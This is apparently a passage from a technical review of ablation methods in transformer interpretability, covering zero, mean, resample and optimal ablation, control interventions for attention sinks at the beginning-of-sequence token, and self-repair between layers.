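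Another option is to change the massive coordinate after normalisation, where even a small change has an effect. In GPT-2 Small, raising it slightly at the first token increases attention to that token for 99.9% of heads and positions in layers 4 to 11, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 show the same trend. These tests show that attention to BOS responds to the massive coordinate, but such small changes can't show whether the sink would remain without it.

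A model's score need not steadily rise or fall as the scaling factor increases. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, scaled the outputs of a group of attention heads in a small mathematics model. Multiplying them by 1.3 raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 56 to 60, but halving them raised it to 63. Halving also cut the score on AIME 2024, a harder competition with only 30 problems, from 13.3% to 3.3%. This is a fall from four correct answers to one, and noise could account for part of it. Still, an experimenter who tried only one factor could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

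### The case against zero

Replacing an MLP's output with zero also removes any constant the MLP normally adds, so the result depends on where the weights store that constant. Suppose that in one of Pythia's parallel layers the MLP's output is $5+\delta$, where $\delta$ averages zero, and attention's output is 1. Subtracting 5 from the MLP's bias and adding 5 to attention's bias would leave the function the model computes unchanged. But zeroing the MLP's output gives a total of 1 in the original model and 6 in the rewritten one. Mean ablation, which replaces the MLP's output with its average, gives 6 in both.

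Models trained with dropout, which randomly sets some internal values to zero during training, are a partial exception. Li and Janson point out that if training sometimes zeroes a component's output, later layers can learn to treat zero as a sign that the component has no information. But dropout also tends to spread each computation over many components, which makes each one harder to interpret.

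The objection to replacing the output with zero is weaker at BOS, because a bias can't account for the massive activation there. The natural baseline is the same MLP's output at an ordinary token, which is so small compared with its BOS output that zero approximates it well.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model's predictions. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing, as they call it, inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the text as a different one or receives a combination of signals it has never processed. Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common inputs, and only one MLP's output distinguishes them. If that information were missing, the best prediction would be 50–50, with a loss of 1 bit. If the experimenter inserts the output from the other input, the model assigns the wrong answer a probability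 of 1 and the loss is infinite.

To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\, g(a),\qquad g(a)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathcal L\big(\mathcal M(x;\,m_p\leftarrow a),\;\mathcal M(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $\mathcal M(x;\,m_p\leftarrow a)$ is its prediction when $a$ replaces the MLP's output, and $\mathcal L$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

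Zero ablation gives a loss of $g(0)$, mean ablation gives $g(\bar m_p)$, and resample ablation gives the average of $g$ over the outputs from other texts. None of these can be below the minimum loss $g(a^*)$. Since the constant $a^*$ carries no information about the text, any extra loss from these methods must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small with prompts about two people, like the one with John and Mary. They ablated each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. By this measure, almost 90% of the loss from zeroing a typical component was unrelated to the information it supplied.

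Optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to swaps between prompts that differ only in the names. Its rank correlation with the swaps was 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

A trained constant also gave clearer results than noise in causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with the constant, then restored attention outputs at the last token in windows of five layers. The best window recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. Around layers 15 to 23, where these outputs seem to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise.

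Optimal ablation has limits, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. If a component normally carries precise information about the text, there may be no neutral constant to replace it with. The optimised constant might also trigger a mechanism that the intact model never uses for the task. At BOS the method doesn't help, because the least harmful constant is the original output, which gives a loss of exactly zero.

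### How much the choice changes published results

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared zero and mean ablation in seven open models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, they found the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They overwrote these coordinates with zeros or mean values and measured how much worse the model became at preferring the grammatical sentence. Across phenomena, the drops from zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

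The five high correlations are weak evidence that replacing with zero and replacing with the mean generally give similar results. The "mean" was a single number, averaged over all coordinates in all layers, and in those five models it was around 0.0001 or smaller, so replacing a coordinate with it was practically the same as replacing it with zero. In GPT-2 XL the number was often far from zero, and the choice mattered a great deal.

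The comparison with random coordinates also changed. Under zero ablation, the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average and random ones by 1.68. Under mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82. The selected coordinates still lowered accuracy more, but the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide a better test of robustness because they use a separate mean for each component and position. They ablated groups of attention heads and MLPs that seemed important for six tasks, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for these groups, and 0.80 or 0.86 for groups of individual MLP neurons, depending on how the researchers selected the neurons. Their overall conclusions held under both methods, though in the two Llama models one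 estimate of how much the neurons mattered fell from nearly 0.5 to below 0.4.

This agreement doesn't apply to the BOS token. If every prompt starts with BOS, position-by-position means leave the outputs there unchanged, while zeros delete them. The results may have matched anyway because removing a whole group of MLPs does so much damage elsewhere in the text.

Miller and colleagues found much greater sensitivity to the ablation method when they re-examined the circuit proposed for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2. A circuit is a small set of components that is supposed to account for a behaviour. To test this one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. The original researchers reported 87%. Miller and colleagues obtained scores from below 0% to above 100% by varying the replacement value, the token positions, and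 whether they ablated whole components or single connections.

When they ablated whole components, resample ablation gave consistently lower scores than mean ablation. The scores under mean ablation also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. The split into average and deviation offers an explanation for both results. An average over $n$ random prompts still contains some of their deviations, so the average squared length of the change is

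$$V\left(1+\frac1n\right)$$

Mean ablation replaces the MLP's output with its average over $n$ prompts. When $n=1$, this is resample ablation, and the expected squared change in the output is $2V$, where $V$ is the output's variance across prompts. The expected squared change falls towards $V$ as $n$ grows. A mean over few prompts is therefore partly a resample ablation, so experimenters should report how many prompts they averaged.

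### Matching the replacement to the question

| Question | Replacement for the MLP's output |
|---|---|
| Does it matter that the MLP wrote anything here? | Zeros |
| Does the part specific to this text matter? | The mean at the same position over many texts |
| Does the output carry the detail that separates two prompts? | The output from a closely matched prompt |
| How much do predictions suffer from the lost information alone? | The optimal constant |
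| Does the sink need this particular output at BOS? | The same MLP's output at an ordinary token |
| Does the length of the BOS vector matter, or only its direction? | The original output, scaled down by powers of ten |

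## Control interventions

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the layer-0 MLP's output at BOS in Llama 3 8B, the attention sink disappeared. That specific output may cause the sink, but the sink might also disappear after any large change to the BOS vector or any disruption of the layer. A control intervention tests one of these rival explanations by making a comparable change elsewhere.

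| Control | Rival explanation | Result to expect if the MLP's output at BOS causes the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the same MLP's output at an ordinary token | The sink needs this MLP at every token | Sink unchanged |
| Delete a later MLP's output at BOS | Any deletion at BOS disrupts the sink | Sink unchanged |
| Delete the same layer's attention output at BOS, with the MLP's output held fixed | The sink depends on what attention adds | Sink unchanged |
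| Replace the MLP's output at BOS with a random vector of equal length | Any long vector at BOS produces a sink | Sink gone, BOS vector still long |
| Add a random vector of equal length to the intact BOS vector | Any change of this size destroys the sink | Sink weaker at most |
| Zero a few random coordinates instead of the massive ones | Any few coordinates would do | Sink unchanged |

These expectations are derived from the equations in earlier sections. No published study appears to have run the full set on the BOS output.

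### Other tokens, layers and sublayers

Deleting the MLP's output at one ordinary token is a weak control, because almost any claim would pass it. In a text of 100 tokens, the deletion changes only one query and one key in the next layer, so the average attention to BOS would hardly change. A stricter test is to delete the output at every token except BOS, which leaves the BOS vector intact but changes the queries of all the other tokens. If the sink weakens, the MLP also contributes to it through those tokens.

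For the second control, a later MLP is better than an earlier one, because an earlier one helps form the input of the MLP under test. But later MLPs add far smaller vectors at BOS, so deleting one shows only that the sink persists after a small change there.

The attention in the tested MLP's own layer is a negative control that needs no extra experiment, because it runs before the MLP and so can't be affected by the deletion. Shi and colleagues found an attention sink already present in the layer where the massive activation appears. That sink must have a source other than the massive activation, and they attribute it to the first token's vector, which points in nearly the same direction for every input.

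Deleting the attention output at BOS removes a term from the residual stream and also changes the MLP's input. The experimenter should therefore run this control twice, once letting the MLP recompute its output and once holding that output at its recorded value. If the sink disappears only when the MLP recomputes its output, the attention output matters because it helps to trigger the MLP.

Earlier attention can help determine which tokens become sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, 2025) studied tokens that turn into sinks halfway through a model, such as at layer 22 of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. At these tokens, they replaced the hidden state, the attention output or the MLP output with an average over non-sink tokens. Replacements in early layers often prevented the later sink, and later replacements worked better.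 The MLP in layer 22 produces the large vector, but earlier layers largely determine which tokens receive it.

Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, found a similar split between MLPs and attention in CLIP, a model that processes images. The MLPs in layers 11 and 12 make a few tokens very large, while attention in layers 9 and 10 determines which ones. When the researchers removed attention from layers 9 to 12, some other tokens became large instead. Measuring attention only to the original sink would have missed this, so every control needs a score for all tokens.

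### Random vectors and random coordinates

To build a random vector as long as the deleted output $m_0$, draw each coordinate of a vector $g$ from a normal distribution and rescale:

$$r=\lVert m_0\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Replacing $m_0$ with $r$ keeps the BOS vector long, so normalisation doesn't magnify its small components as it does when $m_0$ is deleted. If the sink still disappears, that magnification can't be the reason. Compression should persist, because the theorem about one long row holds whatever the row's direction.

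Adding $r$ while keeping $m_0$ moves the residual stream the same distance as the deletion does. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. The addition therefore turns the BOS vector by about 45 degrees, whereas the deletion may leave it pointing in an entirely different direction. Because the two changes are no longer equal in size after normalisation, a sink that survives the addition only partly rules out the size of the change as the explanation.

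Other experiments on internal states also use random vectors as controls. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) added them to check that its effects didn't come from generic noise. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three models could report where in a prompt the experimenters had added a vector representing a concept. With random vectors of matching size, the models got the position right in 0%, 0.84% and 6.71% of trials, far less often than with concept vectors. The study used three sets of 200 random directions and kept all of them regardless of the results.

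Comparing against only a handful of random vectors gives much weaker evidence. When the real vector has a bigger effect than all $k$ random ones, the ranking gives its lowest possible p-value, $1/(k+1)$, which is 0.25 for three vectors and 0.05 for nineteen. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, reports all three of its random vectors and describes them as comparators, not as a significance test.

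The closest control for a deletion is another deletion of equal size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes other features in random order until the removed vector is about as long as the one under test. This would work at the last subject token in factual recall, where many layers add vectors of similar length. At the BOS token, the other outputs are usually far too short to add up to the length of the massive output.

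Random coordinates have the same problem because their values are tiny. Editing them still rules out the idea that the model is fragile to any edit of a few coordinates. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) includes this control when clamping massive coordinates.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* shows why the size of the edit also matters. In Llama 3.2 1B, one coordinate of an early MLP's input at the first token is normally 8.81, and the first token receives 89% of attention in the next layer. Setting the coordinate to −7.5 or below reduced that share to about 46% in ten sentences, but setting it to any value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, left the share near its normal level. An experimenter who only zeroed the coordinate would have concluded that it was irrelevant.

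The study changed other coordinates only in tests that fed random vectors to the MLP, so the sink result has no matching control. Part of the remaining 46% may come from the causal mask, because attention spread evenly over a ten-token sentence would score 29%.

Removing a component can do more damage than removing random ones even when other components matter just as much. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied Mamba, a family of language models that use a recurrent state instead of attention. In Mamba-2, silencing the heads that respond specifically to BOS damaged predictions after BOS much more than silencing equal numbers of random heads, over 30 random draws. But silencing another set of highly active heads, with only 13 of 254 heads in common, did at least as much damage. The best control is therefore often the strongest rival candidate, such as the MLP with the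 second-longest output at BOS.

### Ten conditions in GPT-2

Ran-Milo and colleagues ran a well-controlled study of attention sinks on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using 300 texts split equally among film reviews, mathematics problems and code. GPT-2 adds a learned vector $p_i$ to the token at position $i$. Its queries also include a learned bias that is the same for every token, so a key that matches this bias attracts attention from tokens throughout the text.

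They propose that the first MLP turns the first token's position vector into a massive activation whose key matches the bias. They call the result the effective positional encoding, here $s_i=p_i+\mathrm{MLP}(p_i)$. To test the idea, they compared ten conditions, including the intact model:

| Intervention | Attention to the first token | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
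| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the MLP-processed signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Do the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Zero the first token's word embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the three key columns at the massive coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
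| Zero three random key columns | 0.563 | 100.0% |

Several rows are controls for others. Zeroing the word embedding tests whether the sink depends on which word comes first, and it doesn't. The random key columns test whether any three columns would have the same effect. The raw-vector swap tests whether later layers respond to the original position vector or to the version the MLP has processed.

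The swap acts on the first MLP's outputs $m_0$ and $m_1$. Let $\hat u_i$ be $s_i$ rescaled to length 1, and let $\alpha=m_0\cdot\hat u_0$ be the amount of the first token's signal in its MLP output. Then

$$m_0\leftarrow m_0-\alpha\hat u_0+\alpha\hat u_1,\qquad m_1\leftarrow m_1+\alpha\hat u_0-\alpha\hat u_1$$

The raw-vector control uses the same formula with $p_i$ in place of $s_i$, which also changes $\alpha$. If the MLP's output contains little of the raw position vector, this control moves a much shorter vector and may leave the sink intact for that reason alone. The paper doesn't report $\alpha$ for either swap. A control that moved vectors of the same length would make the comparison stronger.

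### Why the swap does more than the deletion

Skipping all the MLPs leaves half of the attention sink, while the swap removes almost all of it. An even split of attention would give a score of about 0.034, so the first token gets roughly an average share after the swap.

One reason is that the swap also raises another token's attention score, which reduces the first token's share. Suppose a token can attend to 30 tokens, and the exponential of its attention score is 37 for the first token and 1 for each of the others. The first token gets $37/66\approx0.56$ of the attention. If a deletion lowers its 37 to 11.5, it gets $11.5/40.5\approx0.28$. If the second token's value also rises from 1 to 37, the first token's share falls to $11.5/76.5\approx0.15$. This competition explains part of the gap, but not a fall to 0.035.

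The swap must also weaken the first token's key more than the deletion does. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first position's processed signal produces a key that matches the query bias, while the signals at other positions tend to produce keys that point against it. The swap therefore replaces the match with a mismatch, whereas deletion only removes the match.

Normalisation probably adds to the difference. Without the MLPs, the first token still has its raw position vector, and normalisation magnifies it because the massive vector is gone. After the swap, the first token's vector is still long, so normalisation keeps suppressing the raw position vector. Removing all position vectors cuts the sink to 0.099, which fits the idea that position information supports much of the sink that remains without the MLPs. Skipping every MLP also changes the other tokens, which may account for part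 of the drop.

These explanations come from the published results and haven't been tested directly. Deleting only the first MLP's output at the first token would avoid the damage to the rest of the model. Changing the first token but not the second would remove the competition.

Together, the two interventions suggest that the MLP's signal determines where the sink forms when it is present, but that the first position can support a weaker sink without it. Skipping the MLPs gives a necessity score of 0.50, which on its own would have led a researcher to look for a second mechanism behind the other half of the sink. The swap gives a score of 0.94, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that the signal explains nearly all of the sink.

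The necessity scores for the query bias, the MLPs and the position vectors are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.82. They add up to 1.87, which is more than 1, because all three belong to the same chain of computation, so necessity scores are not shares of a total.

### Moving the output to another token

To test sufficiency, the experimenter can add the BOS output $m_0$ to an ordinary token, say at position 10, and check whether later tokens begin to attend to that token. As a control, the experimenter can add a random vector of the same norm at the same position. If the original sink stays in place, any new sink will share attention with it. A head that gave BOS 90% of its attention would give each of two equally attractive sinks about 47%, since $9/(9+9+1)\approx0.47$. Deleting $m_0$ at BOS at the same time avoids this split and tests whether the sink moves with the vector.

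The sink score also needs an adjustment. Tokens before position 10 can't attend to it, so the average should include only tokens that can:

$$\text{score}_k=\frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=k}^{T-1}\alpha_{tk}$$

Near the end of a text, this averages over very few tokens, so *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) considers only positions with at least $T/8$ later tokens.

No published study appears to have moved only the MLP's output at BOS, but several have moved whole tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* inserted an end-of-sequence token at various positions, and it became the strongest sink in 88–95% of tests on models with standard attention. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the 16th token and found a sink at BOS's new position. The first position also remained a sink, and in Llama 2 7B its score fell only from 0.932 to 0.918. Either the token or the position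 can therefore produce a sink. But moving a token also moves its embedding and everything computed from it, so these results don't show that the MLP's output is sufficient to produce one.

Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, came closer. Their model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, transcribes speech from sound and lip movements, and it had sinks at BOS and at tokens 20 and 21. They rotated the hidden states of tokens 20 and 21 to point in the same direction as the nearest non-sink token, without changing their length:

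$$x_i\leftarrow\lVert x_i\rVert\,\frac{x_j}{\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

The sinks and massive activations at both tokens disappeared. Rotating an ordinary token, number 10, to point in the BOS direction produced a sink and massive activations at that token.

The rotation experiment is good evidence that direction matters, because it works both ways and holds the vector's length fixed at the moment of the change. It also suggests that the BOS direction triggers a later MLP, since rotation alone doesn't make an ordinary vector massive. But the rotation replaces the whole hidden state, including whatever the embedding and attention contributed. Rotating only the MLP's output would test that output specifically.

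The transplant should also be repeated with the copied MLP output scaled to several lengths. Wong and colleagues found that the strength of secondary sinks relative to BOS rose with the logarithm of the length of the MLP output that formed them. If this relation is causal, a half-length copy should produce a somewhat weaker sink.

### Restoring part of what was deleted

After deleting the MLP's output at BOS, an experimenter can restore one effect of that output at a time. No published study appears to have run these restorations, so the following predictions are all derived rather than measured.

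Restoring the clean BOS key in the next layer brings back that layer's attention pattern exactly, because the queries and the other keys haven't changed yet. The intervention does test whether the sink returns in deeper layers, where the queries change. Restoring only the clean value can't bring back the sink in the next layer, since attention weights don't depend on values, but it could still repair some of the model's predictions.

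*Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) gives a formula for restoring a single token that separates these effects. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the attention weight on BOS before and after restoring its key, $v$ its value in the ablated run, $\varepsilon$ the change from restoring that value, and $\bar y$ the weighted average value of the other tokens. The head's output changes by

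$$\Delta y=(p'-p)(v-\bar y)+p'\varepsilon$$

With values that are single numbers, suppose the ablation lowers the weight on BOS from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises its value from 0.1 to 2, while the other tokens average 1:

| Restored | Weight on BOS | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Key only | 0.9 | 1.90 |
| Value only | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Key and value | 0.9 | 0.19 |

Restoring the key fully recovers the attention pattern but moves the output further from 0.19, its level in the intact model, because the head now gives 90% of its attention to a value that is no longer small. An experimenter who restored only the keys and measured only the loss might therefore wrongly conclude that the sink was harmful.

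Removal experiments in intact models support treating keys and values separately. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that zeroing the largest coordinate of the sink's keys substantially reduces attention to the sink. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that zeroing the sink's value vector changed the direction of many heads' outputs, even though that vector is normally short.

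A third restoration puts back only the few largest coordinates of $m_0$. If $Y$ is the sink score, the recovery is

$$R=\frac{Y_{\text{restored}}-Y_{\text{ablated}}}{Y_{\text{intact}}-Y_{\text{ablated}}}$$

If $R$ is close to 1, the massive coordinates are enough without the rest of the output. The matching control restores everything except those coordinates. In GPT-2, full recovery from those coordinates alone seems less likely, because 65% of the sink survived when Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the three massive coordinates' key columns.

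### Sampling and reporting

Every text should go through both the intact and the ablated model, so that the experimenter can analyse the difference for each text. If $d_i$ is the difference for text $i$, $\bar d$ its mean over $n$ texts and $s_d$ its standard deviation, a 95% interval is roughly

$$\bar d\pm 2\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

Pairing helps because some texts have stronger sinks than others in both runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.035 in each run and a correlation of 0.9 between runs, the within-text differences have a standard deviation of 0.016. Comparing separate sets of texts would require about ten times as many texts in each run for the same precision. The unit of analysis should be the text, because tokens and heads within a text aren't independent.

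The sink also varies much more across texts once the position vectors are removed. Ran-Milo and colleagues report twice the standard error of each mean, which is 0.004 for the intact model and 0.015 without position vectors. With 300 texts, these correspond to standard deviations of about 0.035 and 0.13. Separate results for reviews, mathematics and code might show why the variation increases.

Researchers should fix the layer, token positions, outcome and cutoff before the main run. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends making these choices on one set of data and measuring the effect on another. This matters most in factual recall, where picking the best of many layers on the same prompts used to measure its effect would exaggerate that effect. The cutoff should also cover the controls, for instance by requiring the BOS deletion to lower the sink rate by at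 least 0.5 and each control to lower it by less than 0.05.

Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four ways to measure sinks in Mamba would pick out much the same units as their own method, and they set a cutoff in advance, an overlap score above 0.4. The actual overlaps were 0.07 to 0.15, so they reported a failed prediction. Without the cutoff, they could have presented these values as evidence that the methods agree, because they exceed the chance level of about 0.05.

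Finally, the experiment should measure abilities that the claimed mechanism doesn't involve. If deleting MLP outputs at "Space Needle" stops the model from answering "Seattle", the model should still be able to complete a sentence about another subject in the same prompt. For BOS, useful checks are the loss on ordinary text and accuracy on a simple retrieval task. When Jiang and Zhang silenced the BOS-specific heads in the largest Mamba-2 model, the number of texts in which it found a hidden item fell from 30 of 30 to 0 of 30, so the damage extended well beyond the tokens next to BOS.

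However, losing a sink does not always harm a model. Anand and colleagues trained their speech model to keep other tokens from pointing in the BOS direction, which removed the sinks at intermediate tokens. In the hardest lip-reading test, the word error rate fell from 45.2% to 34.1%. The model could adapt during this training, whereas a model under ablation cannot.

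## When later layers or other MLPs make up for the loss

An MLP's output can matter even when removing it doesn't change the result. Another MLP may supply the same vector in every run, or a later layer may write something new because the vector is missing. In both cases the sink survives, or the model still answers "Seattle", and an experimenter who measured only that result would wrongly conclude that the output was irrelevant.

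### When either write is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 each add 100 to the same coordinate at BOS, and the rest of the BOS vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to that coordinate. Later heads give BOS an average attention of 0.9 if its normalised vector points along the coordinate, and almost none otherwise. With both writes, the cosine between the vector and the coordinate is 0.99999. Deleting either write lowers it only to 0.99995, so the attention sink stays, but deleting both lowers it to 0 and removes the sink. Long parallel writes are redundant because an extra one hardly changes the vector's direction, and normalisation removes the length it adds.

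Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the drops in the outcome when the experimenter deletes one write, and $E_{AB}$ the drop when both go. The interaction is whatever the single effects fail to predict:

$$I_{AB}=E_{AB}-E_A-E_B$$

The opposite case can arise inside a gated MLP, which multiplies two functions of its input. If one earlier write sets the gate to 10 and another sets the value it multiplies to 10, the MLP outputs about 100. Deleting either write reduces the output to 0.

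| | Delete A | Delete B | Sum | Delete both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either write is enough (sink score) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Both writes are needed (MLP output) | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | −100 |

Adding up single effects would credit neither write with the sink, and would credit the other pair with twice the output that exists.

In the sink example, the layer-3 MLP writes the same 100 whether or not the layer-1 write is there. Suppose instead that it writes 100 only when the layer-1 write is missing. Researchers call this self-repair. The total effect of deleting the layer-1 write is still zero, but the direct effect, measured with later writes frozen, is now the loss of the whole sink. Comparing the total and direct effects therefore reveals self-repair. It does not reveal a permanent duplicate, because both effects are then zero. Finding a duplicate requires deleting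 both writes together.

### Self-repair between layers

An early case came from GPT-2 Small on the John-and-Mary task. Three attention heads, the name movers, help write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name movers changes the logit margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

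McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts. They resample-ablated one sublayer at a time at the last token and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because a deletion can also disrupt later layers.

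Two responses accounted for the gap. When the attention in layer 18 was ablated, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally push the preferred answer down, also pushed it down less. At middle depths, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response matched the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs.

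Dropout during training had been a leading explanation for this compensation, because it would teach a model to cope with missing parts. Chinchilla 7B compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by itself, but they call this conjecture.

In their experiments, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the logits, because early layers affect the logits mostly through later layers that use their output. Measuring self-repair on the logits therefore reveals little about such layers, and the same problem may arise in the first-token case.

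### Normalisation, neurons and heads

Rushing and Nanda narrowed the ablation to single attention heads and used broader data, drawn from ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They then split self-repair into changes in later heads, changes in later MLPs, and a remainder due to the final normalisation.

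The normalisation part needs no component to respond at all. With $S$ and $\tilde S$ again the sizes of the stream before and after the ablation, a head with nothing but the final normalisation after it has the effect

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{\tilde S}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{\tilde S}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a token with a logit of 15, to which the head contributes 0.3. If zeroing the head shrinks the stream so that $S/\tilde S=1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30-0.306=-0.006$, and the head looks useless. At a ratio of 1.03 the change is $0.45-0.309=+0.14$, so deleting a helpful head raises the score.

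When Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, the correct logit sometimes rose even though the head had been helping. Only the normalisation comes after that head, because the model runs attention and the MLP in parallel. For another head in the same layer, they took the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The residual stream shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

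Normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over heads in many layers. The researchers capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were too extreme to average, and they recommend treating this rough figure only as an indication of direction.

Some of the repair in MLPs came from a few neurons that normally cancel part of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the pair adds 0.3. Deleting the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of the 1 predicted by the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama 7B, the most active such neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for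 repair on more than 16% of tokens.

Later heads can also take over a task. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can often do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. They found some support for this in heads that contribute less when the experimenter adds each head's own output to its input. But heads that copy from the previous token or continue a repeated pattern don't seem to have backups, which counts against the idea. The amount of repair also varied so much from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original contribution, that they doubted any single mechanism could explain it.

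### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is a single mechanism and that it operates before any ablation. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

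Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 inserts the partner's value.

On this scale, zero ablation can reverse or strengthen the signal instead of removing it. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, $m=4$ and $\Delta=-4$, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which overshoots the opposite signal. For the false statement, $\Delta=4$ and the dose is +2, which strengthens the original signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 on a balanced dataset, but the dose for an individual statement can be far from 0.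 If the dataset mean were 5, this true statement would get a dose of 0.5, and one whose pair had activations of 4.1 and 3.9 would get a dose of 10. In resample ablation, the dose depends on the text that supplies the replacement activation.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components respond. They chose single neurons, and single directions in the outputs of heads and MLPs, whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". The contribution $E_r$ of direction $r$ is the verdict margin lost when its activation takes the value from the partner statement, with the core at the chosen dose throughout. Between doses of −1 and 1, it lay close to a straight line:

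$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions downstream of the core. In 52 of these, called counterweights, the slope was negative. They work against the core's signal, so their contribution rises as that signal weakens. The other 16, called relays, had positive slopes and pass the signal on. One Gemma neuron in layer 38 lowered the margin by 2.1 in the intact model, summed over a true and a false statement, and raised it by 1.1 at a dose of −1.

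A single deletion can't reveal the shape of the curve. A backup that switches on after a failure would give a curve that stays flat over the first doses and then rises, whereas a component that always opposes the core gives a straight line. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is the release of opposition that was already present. They could also use the weights alone to partly predict which directions have steep slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

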